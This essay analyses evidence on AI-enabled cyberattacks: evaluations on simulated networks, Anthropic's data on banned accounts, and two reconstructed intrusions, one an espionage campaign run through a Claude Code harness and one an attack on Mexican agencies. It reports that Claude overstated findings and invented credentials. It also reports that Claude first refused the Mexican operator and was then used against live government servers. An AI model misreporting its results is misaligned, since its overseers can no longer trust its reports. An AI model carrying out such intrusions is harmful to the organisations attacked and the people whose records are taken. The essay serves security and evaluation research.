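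Anthropic later used the Equifax replica to compare generations of models. The table also includes the result for Sonnet 4 from Singer and colleagues. The two groups of tests may have used different prompts, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

| Model | Software | Result on the Equifax replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ordinary tools | Gave up without finding the targets |
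| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Incalmo | Took data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary tools | Took data from one database |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary tools | Succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts |

Within a few generations, models began to do unaided what had previously required a specialised toolkit. This matters for predicting misuse because a criminal who needs only a model and ordinary tools doesn't have to find or build special software. But on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's comparison, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress without Incalmo. In the successful attempt Anthropic describes, it took data from at least two databases, far fewer than the older model had taken with the toolkit.

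Sonnet 4.5 also had an advantage over the original attackers. They had two months of public information about the flaw in 2017, whereas a model trained years later could learn from everything written about it since. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw at once and reproduced an existing exploit. Its success on the replica is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into an unfamiliar network through a newly discovered flaw, though it is better evidence that one could breach companies that have left old flaws unpatched, as Equifax had.

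Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because safeguards in the public versions blocked attempts to carry out attacks. The results therefore exclude these models, some of which might have done better than those tested.

### The UK institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges that don't copy any particular breach. Its 32-step corporate range is called The Last Ones, and its industrial range is called Cooling Tower. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, so neither range tests whether a model can break in.

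In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit.

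AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

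OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. AISI saw this as part of a broader trend of cyber capabilities emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes the results of a later version of Mythos Preview, which also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

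| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

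With only ten attempts per model, some of these differences could be due to chance. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the later version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of it.

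Models' measured cyber capabilities have also grown faster than the institute estimated. The institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, Help Net Security reported, and newer models then surpassed the earlier projections. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly 3 times as long at the older rate and almost 6 times as long at the newer one.

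### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is also artificial in that its builders put a route to the goal into the network, so there is always one for a model to find. The institute tried to remove this advantage in its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose builders analysed likely threats, reviewed the security of the design and did not intentionally plant a way in. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, when developing its harder ranges.

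On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

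Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A computing cost that low would hardly deter a criminal who expected to extort thousands of dollars.

Thesis9 also lists several reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes it harder to tell how Astra would have done from the intended starting point. It matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol had the same head start and still failed.

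The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it was reliable on this network but not that it would be equally reliable on others. Even on Zero Energy, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. To find out how well the result generalises, the institute would need to test the model on many hardened networks, much as Singer and colleagues tested theirs on 40 weak ones.

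*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives some idea of how much results vary with the target. It compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The newer model clearly did better in both evaluations, but it often failed on Irregular's targets. Both models also scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

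AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). It described the results as a sign that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. In response, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The NCSC changed its advice because of a test result, without waiting for a comparable attack on a real company.

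### How real attacks differ

The network tests are probably easier than many real attacks because they have no defenders. An intrusion that takes five hours or more gives a security team time to notice it and cut off the attacker. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack carries an independent 5% chance that defenders will detect and stop it. An attacker who could otherwise complete every step would then finish only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, the attacker would finish about 72% of the time. The same score on an undefended range could therefore correspond to very different results in real attacks, depending on how alert the victim is and how quietly the model works.

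Tests of evasion could help narrow this range. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues included challenges in which the model had to avoid detection systems. After the April 2026 result, AISI said it would build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but still had nobody responding to the attack.

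Real attackers also have to find a target and get into it, whereas the institute's models started with some access. But real attackers can usually choose whom to attack, which gives them an advantage over the models in these tests. If a model that completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts had the same 30% chance against each of ten similar companies, and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed against at least one of them 97% of the time. A score averaged over many attempts therefore means something different for criminals who can extort another company after a failure than for a spy who needs documents from one particular ministry.

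Failure also has less serious consequences on a range, where testers can restore the network and try again after a model sets off an alarm. A real operator may lose access to the victim, expose tools that took months to develop or face arrest. The company that provides the model may also ban the operator's account. These risks could make attackers work more slowly, avoid well-defended targets or supervise the model more closely, even if it performed well on its own in a test.

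GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards were off in the Zero Energy test, so the result is more relevant to people who have unrestricted access to the model, steal it or get around its safeguards. It does not show what an ordinary customer could do. It may also indicate what will later be possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, and that the gap had since narrowed. But it cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

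## What records of banned accounts show

Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do on tasks the testers chose. The companies that run the models can also see what attackers ask for, and Anthropic has published the largest body of such data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity.

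### How the accounts became data

Anthropic identified the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It investigated and banned more accounts than the 832 in the sample, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. Someone banned after one alarming request would probably have left too little detail, so heavy users are probably overrepresented.

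The researchers summarized each account's activity and extracted the attack techniques described in the summary. They matched these to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which groups techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques, with 13,873 observations.

Each observation appears to be one technique recorded for one account, since accounts average 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. If so, a person who sought help with the same technique a hundred times would add only one observation, and the total is a poor measure of how much malicious work Claude did.

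An observation also does not show that an attack took place. Anthropic shared an earlier version of the data with Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of security breaches. According to its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the data includes both actors who had Claude write code for a technique and actors who had it carry out the technique. An observation under "data collection" could therefore refer to a theft or to a program that nobody ran.

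### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts, and sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk.

| Part | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to enable the requested harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
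| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

Claude grades the actor's technical skill based on the prompts and tools used. The second part, vulnerability, refers to what the model and its interface could contribute, whereas in risk analysis the term usually refers to weaknesses in the target. None of the three parts directly measures how well the victim was defended.

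Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserved defenders' attention and needed a score that remained useful when one part was missing or unclear.

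Imagine an actor who announces a plan to extort companies and has Claude write working ransomware, but whom investigators cannot connect to any victim. Suppose they award 28 of 35 points for threat, 28 of 35 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding the points gives 56 out of 100. To multiply the parts, one can express each as a fraction of its maximum, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0. The actor would look as harmless as somebody with no bad intentions at all. If investigators later found a victim and awarded 15 of 30 points for impact, the sum would rise to 71 and the product to 0.32, or 32 out of 100. (Anthropic's scheme also counts potential consequences, so a real account like this might earn some impact points from the start.)

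Because the points are added together, an attack can score high even if it is unlikely to work. Guru and colleagues warn that their scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful" and only measure how concerning a case is. The imaginary extortionist, with 56 points and no victims, would score about the same as the average account that used Claude for lateral movement. Researchers would still need to find out which attacks succeeded before they could use the 832 accounts to check an evaluation's predictive validity.

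### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Far fewer used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
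| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Four tactics used mostly in the later stages of an attack (lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, moving data out of the network and causing damage) together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers used models less for decisions inside a live network, where they have to adapt to what they find.

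This pattern roughly matches Google DeepMind's analysis of past attacks, which had identified preparing tools as a common bottleneck. The match is only rough because frequent requests for a task don't show that Claude did it well.

The low figure for lateral movement, 6.5%, is harder to interpret. Claude may have been bad at it, or attackers may not have needed help. The bans also cut the records short. If Anthropic closed an account while its owner was still writing malware, the owner could not go on to use Claude inside a victim's network. Other attackers may have got into a network and continued with ordinary hacking tools or another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many attackers use AI for lateral movement, and an even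 poorer measure of how well models can do it.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found no other technique as strongly associated with high risk. Some of this association probably comes from how the score works. When investigators see an account operating inside a victim's network, they have evidence of real consequences, which earns points for impact.

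### Skill and breadth of technique

Security teams have traditionally judged how dangerous attackers are partly by their technical skill and the range of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that neither was closely related to the risk score. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Because the score includes points for skill, they removed those points before comparing it with skill, and found a correlation of 0.28. Skill and number of techniques therefore each account for less than 8% of the variation in the scores.

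The most skilled actors used only a few more techniques than the least skilled, about 20 on average compared with about 16, according to Guru and colleagues in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). They argue that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-funded and experienced group five years ago, but that AI now lets less skilled people do work that used to require expertise.

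If they are right, this is evidence of uplift from real use, which is hard to get any other way. But a weak correlation can have other causes. Claude infers skill from what people type, and it will sometimes get this wrong. It could mistake an expert who gives short instructions for a beginner, or a beginner who pastes in someone else's code for an expert. Such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. The choice of accounts could also make it look weaker. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had reason to ban, so an unskilled person would appear in it only if something else about the account was worrying. Skill could matter more among all the people who try to use Claude for attacks than among these 832.

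The correlations also involve the risk score, which does not measure whether attacks succeed. Unskilled actors might ask for the same dangerous things as skilled ones but fail far more often. To show that AI had closed the gap, Anthropic would need to know how the attacks turned out.

Counting techniques also doesn't measure how independently the model worked. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It differed from them in using a harness that let Claude link the stages of an attack with little human input. MITRE's catalogue has no category for this. The account data is therefore least informative about autonomy, which evaluators try to measure on cyber ranges.

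### The rise between half-years

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Chance does not plausibly explain this rise of about 23 percentage points. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would produce a gap of more than 7 points less than 5% of the time.

Nearly all of the accounts at "medium risk or higher" were at medium risk. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier version of the data were at high or critical risk. Most of the change therefore came from a larger share of accounts reaching medium risk.

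A fairly small change in scores could have caused this jump if many accounts were close to the line. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, the average would have to rise by about 0.58 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, that would be about 6 points out of 100.

Guru and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to more actors with low or moderate skill asking for help with live operations. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and its use to automate the removal of data rose by 6.2%. Its use to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit the explanation, but the researchers call the shift subtle. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

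They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic might have started catching careful, more dangerous actors it would have missed a few months earlier. It might also have gathered more evidence about each account, giving investigators more reasons to award points. Either change would raise the share of riskier accounts even if attackers behaved exactly as before.

The scoring system could have added to the rise. Accounts earn points for what the model can contribute, and Anthropic released several stronger models during the year, so the same request from the same person could score higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. The increase in danger would be real, but it would come from the model rather than a change in the attacker.

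Accounts also get more points for using Claude Code or the API than for using the chat interface, so a shift towards coding agents would raise scores too. Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between users of different interfaces, which suggests this effect was small. But 80% of the actors used Claude Code, so there were relatively few others to compare them with.

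Guru and colleagues also claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but the size of their sample is poor evidence for this. The version Verizon used had 793 accounts from 11 months, or about 72 a month, and the final version added only 39 accounts for the twelfth month. Anthropic may not have finished investigating the most recent cases, and the total also depends on how many accounts had enough detail to classify. The total could therefore move in the opposite direction to misuse.

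Anthropic was also scoring misuse of its own product. Its staff chose the accounts and designed the score, and its model, Claude, graded the actors' skill. The company might want the danger to look large, to support its case for restricting powerful models, or small, to reassure customers. Outsiders cannot easily check the scores because the original conversations are private. When the researchers removed technical skill from the score, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). The ranking therefore does not depend much on Claude's judgement of skill, but this doesn't show that the other judgements were right.

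The rise is large enough to take seriously, and the modest move towards work inside networks gives some support to the researchers' explanation. But the jump from 33% to 56% doesn't measure how much more dangerous attackers became. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the later accounts the older detection methods would have caught, and how those accounts would have scored.

### Verizon's breach data

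Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from November 2024 to October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. Its researchers compared how attackers first got into victims' systems in these breaches with the kinds of first access that banned users had sought Claude's help with.

| Route into a victim's systems | Share of AI-assisted first-access techniques | Share of breaches |
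|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 32% | 31% |

Phishing was the most common of the AI-assisted techniques, but its share of breaches was the same as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI help might not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This resembles the earlier finding that phishing did not surge after the release of ChatGPT, and it has a similar weakness, because the number of successful phishing attacks can rise while their share stays constant if other kinds of breach also become more common. Verizon counted many more breaches than in previous years, but it had also expanded its sources, so the higher total doesn't establish that breaches became more common. Its report also doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might have made more difference.

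The share of breaches that involved exploiting software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, and Verizon was concerned that attackers also commonly used AI for this. But organisations also became slower to fix flaws. In 2025, they completely fixed only 26% of their flaws that were on a US government list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. Attackers could have benefited from the slower repairs without any help from AI.

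Verizon also asked whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For each technique in the account data, its researchers counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

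The method is good at finding rare techniques but cannot identify new ones, because every observation had to fit an existing category. An original way of doing something familiar would be recorded as an ordinary technique. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" doesn't mean novel. Tier 2 in Anthropic's risk tiers requires a model to develop new offensive methods, and the low share of rare techniques is weak evidence that models were not doing this. Verizon also warned that rapid progress in AI might make its assessment obsolete by the time it was published in May 2026.

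### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI publishes mostly case studies. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives one overall figure, more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because it covers scams and covert influence operations as well as cyber activity, and a network can include several accounts. OpenAI concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) also presents case studies, both of influence operations.

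OpenAI's conclusion about familiar methods agrees with Verizon's, and the account data is compatible with both. A harness that links known techniques into a largely autonomous attack can still make an operator more dangerous. Guru and colleagues mainly add a claim about this way of organising techniques, although they could not count it with MITRE's categories.

Google has a wider range of evidence because its threat intelligence group sees how people misuse Gemini and also learns from Mandiant's investigations, which show some attacks from the victim's side. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. In May, Google described attackers shifting from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. By November,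 it was reporting that they were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents.

These reports suggest a change in the same direction as Anthropic's data. Because Google uses partly different evidence, its agreement makes it less likely that better detection at Anthropic explains the whole rise. The agreement is much weaker evidence about the size of the change, because Google's judgements of a trend don't share a scale with the risk score Anthropic designed for its own accounts.

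## Two intrusions reconstructed in detail

Records of banned accounts cover many users but show little of how any single attack unfolded. Two intrusions left enough evidence to reconstruct them stage by stage. Anthropic reconstructed a Chinese espionage campaign from logs of how the attackers used Claude. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reconstructed an intrusion into Mexican government agencies from files on the attacker's servers.

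### An espionage campaign seen by the provider

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its extent, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group's targets were about 30 organisations in several countries and included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

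The group had built a harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness divided the work among several instances of Claude. It could handle several targets at once and continue a campaign across sessions on different days. Most of the tools it gave Claude were publicly available security programs, and the group relied very little on its own malware.

Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from gathering information to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take at the end. Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and the operators each worked. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and getting into a system, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours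 extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the credentials it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is hard to judge how much of the time saved was spent on checking.

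The number of successes is also hard to interpret. SC Media calculated that a handful of 30 targets is a success rate of roughly 10–17%, and suggested that either the targets' defences had worked well or the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. Anthropic may also have interrupted the campaign before the group had finished with some of its targets. There is no figure for how often the same group would have succeeded without AI. Some press coverage treated targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing Anthropic's claim as a breach of at least 30 organisations, which overstates the number of confirmed victims at least sixfold if a handful means five or fewer.

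### The estimate of 80 to 90%

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The company based these estimates on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign generated thousands of requests and sustained a rate of several operations per second.

Nobody can type that fast, so software must have been sending the requests. But ordinary scanning programs also work that fast, so the pace alone doesn't show how many decisions the model made. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic concluded from this that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

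Anthropic does not say what the percentages measure. If they measure time, the two examples put the operator's share between about 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges are combined, which is mostly below Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20%. If they measure the number of actions, the operator's share would probably be a few per cent at most, since there were only a few approvals for each target among thousands of requests. The published figure looks more like an overall judgement by people who had read the logs than a calculation.

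It also seems to leave out the work of building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. Including it could lower the figure a great deal. Suppose a campaign consists of work that would take people 100 hours, of which Claude does 85, and that the harness took people 200 hours to build. Claude's share is then 85 out of 300 hours, or 28%. If the group uses the same harness for ten such campaigns, Claude's share rises to 850 out of 1,200 hours, or 71%. A highly automated campaign can therefore require a lot of skilled human work beforehand, which saves labour overall only if the group reuses the harness in enough campaigns.

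Klein also described more human checking than one might expect from the report's summary, which describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". For instance, after Claude listed what it had found about a target, it waited for a person to review the list before testing for weaknesses. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack at which a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work. Klein said this human involvement was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic.

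### The dispute over evidence

Many security researchers were unhappy that they could check so little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all standard and that existing security products could detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "marketing guff" but accepted that AI was a "super boost". The site's own requests for technical information went unanswered.

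Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. This partly answers Beaumont, because the recipients could search for the same attackers. It does little to support the claim about autonomy, which also drew criticism in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Outsiders would need to see at least a sample of the logs to check the 80 to 90% figure.

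Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said the public did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the model's output was. Anthropic also did not specify the model version, referring only to "Claude" and "Claude Code".

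The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. This schedule suggests that the operators had regular jobs in China, but it doesn't show who employed them. When SC Media examined the report, no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution.

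Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted to be detected in order to send Washington a message. This is speculation, and the group may instead have found Claude Code better than the alternatives and accepted the risk of detection.

Anthropic's mixed incentives matter here too. It used the report to argue that its models are essential for cyber defence, and a dramatic case helps that argument. But Anthropic also described the model's errors prominently. Its staff used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data. Claude made errors when working for the attackers, so it would help to know how the staff checked its analysis.

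Anthropic directly observed the traffic between the operators and Claude, including the commands Claude issued. It inferred who the operators were and how much of the work the model did. It also believes the group handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted, but it does not describe its evidence for this. It suggests that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way, which goes beyond its evidence because it says it can see only how people use Claude.

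The case is strong evidence that an organised group used AI in real intrusions, but weaker evidence of uplift. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. If a single operator replaced such a team, the human contribution would be about 10%, which fits the other estimate, but both estimates come from Anthropic and neither is a measurement. The gain would also be mainly in labour, since Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and it might have been able to hire the other nine people. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially run attacks of this size, but a campaign that required a specially built harness and expert supervision is weak evidence for that.

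### The Mexican intrusion, session by session

A few months later, researchers at Gambit obtained a much more detailed record of another case, an attack on the Mexican government. They found the material, which included long conversations with Claude, while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Gambit published a short account on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*.

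SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises the technical report, traces the operation to November 2025, when the operator organised project files and instructions before touching any live target. The intrusions started in late December. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), another security company's analysis of files from a server the attacker controlled, dates the first activity to 27 December.

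The first victim was Mexico's federal tax authority. Claude initially refused to help, but about 40 minutes later the operator was running code on a live government server. The work was quick and full of failed attempts. In one stretch, Claude edited its scripts eight times in seven minutes. Anthropic told Bloomberg that Claude kept refusing some requests later in the campaign.

Once inside the tax authority's network, the operator began using a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A custom program collected information about 305 internal servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 structured reports. These reports helped the operator decide what to do next with Claude. SOCRadar points out that studying a network from the inside often slows attackers down, and that GPT-4.1 helped remove this delay.

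The campaign then spread to other institutions, some of which may have been opportunistic targets. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, describes the operator using Claude to find out which other agencies held identity data, in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). In January 2026 the operator got into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey. By the campaign's end in mid-February, the operator had also built a service that retrieved taxpayers' details from live government systems and a tool that used such data to forge tax certificates.

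The technical report counts 34 sessions with Claude Code, in which the operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. If the sessions cover the whole period from 27 December to mid-February, there were about two every three days. An average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands, or about five commands per prompt, so the operator was giving instructions frequently, even though Claude carried out several steps between them. The averages may hide long stretches in which Claude worked alone and others in which the operator corrected it line by line.

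Claude Code generated about 75% of the remote commands. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80 to 90% in the espionage campaign, which is a judgement about effort rather than a count of commands. In a count, listing the files in a folder counts the same as breaking into a database. The two figures therefore don't show that the Chinese group automated slightly more of its work. The 75% also leaves out the analysis by GPT-4.1, which would raise the share of the work done by AI, and the operator's preparations in November, which might lower it.

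### Denials and changing counts

Many of the institutions that Gambit named as victims denied it. The table shows what the attacker took or reached, according to SOCRadar's list from Gambit's technical report, alongside the responses in Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026).

| Institution | Gambit's finding | Response in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records taken | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
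| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records taken | Had identified no breach in recent months |
| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims taken | Denied a breach, saying only federal networks were affected |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 bid records taken | Had detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
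| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records taken | No response |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property owner records taken | No response |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records taken | No response |
| State of Tamaulipas | System that manages user accounts compromised | No response |
| Mexico City health department | Email server exploited | Not among the victims Bloomberg named |

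Some of these denials conflict with Gambit's account less than they seem. The water utility's statement covers only the second half of 2025, and the intrusion there began in January 2026. Jalisco's claim that only federal networks were affected is hard to reconcile with the denials from the tax authority and the electoral institute, both federal bodies. The tax authority contradicts Gambit most directly, but a search of access logs can miss an intruder who uses genuine credentials. All the institutions were also responding to Gambit's first, much less detailed account. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, though Bloomberg could not establish whether these were part of the same attack.

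Reports also differ on the number of victims. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) counts the tax authority and "at least 8" other government organisations. Bloomberg named eight in all. The technical report lists nine, the ninth being Mexico City's health department. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, also citing Gambit, counts ten government agencies and a financial institution that is not among the nine. The count depends partly on what makes an institution a victim. The attacker gained access in Tamaulipas and at the health department, but the technical report's list mentions no records stolen from either. Counting only institutions that lost records would leave seven.

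Other details changed between February and April. Gambit first described "a small group of individuals" and later a single operator. Bloomberg reported that the activity lasted about a month, whereas the technical report covers about seven weeks. Gambit listed 295 stolen civil records in February and about 220 million in April. The earlier figure was almost certainly a slip, perhaps a missing "million", but Live Science quoted it unchanged. Such revisions are normal as investigators work through a large set of files, but they mean that an incident database entry written in February would describe the attack differently from one written in April.

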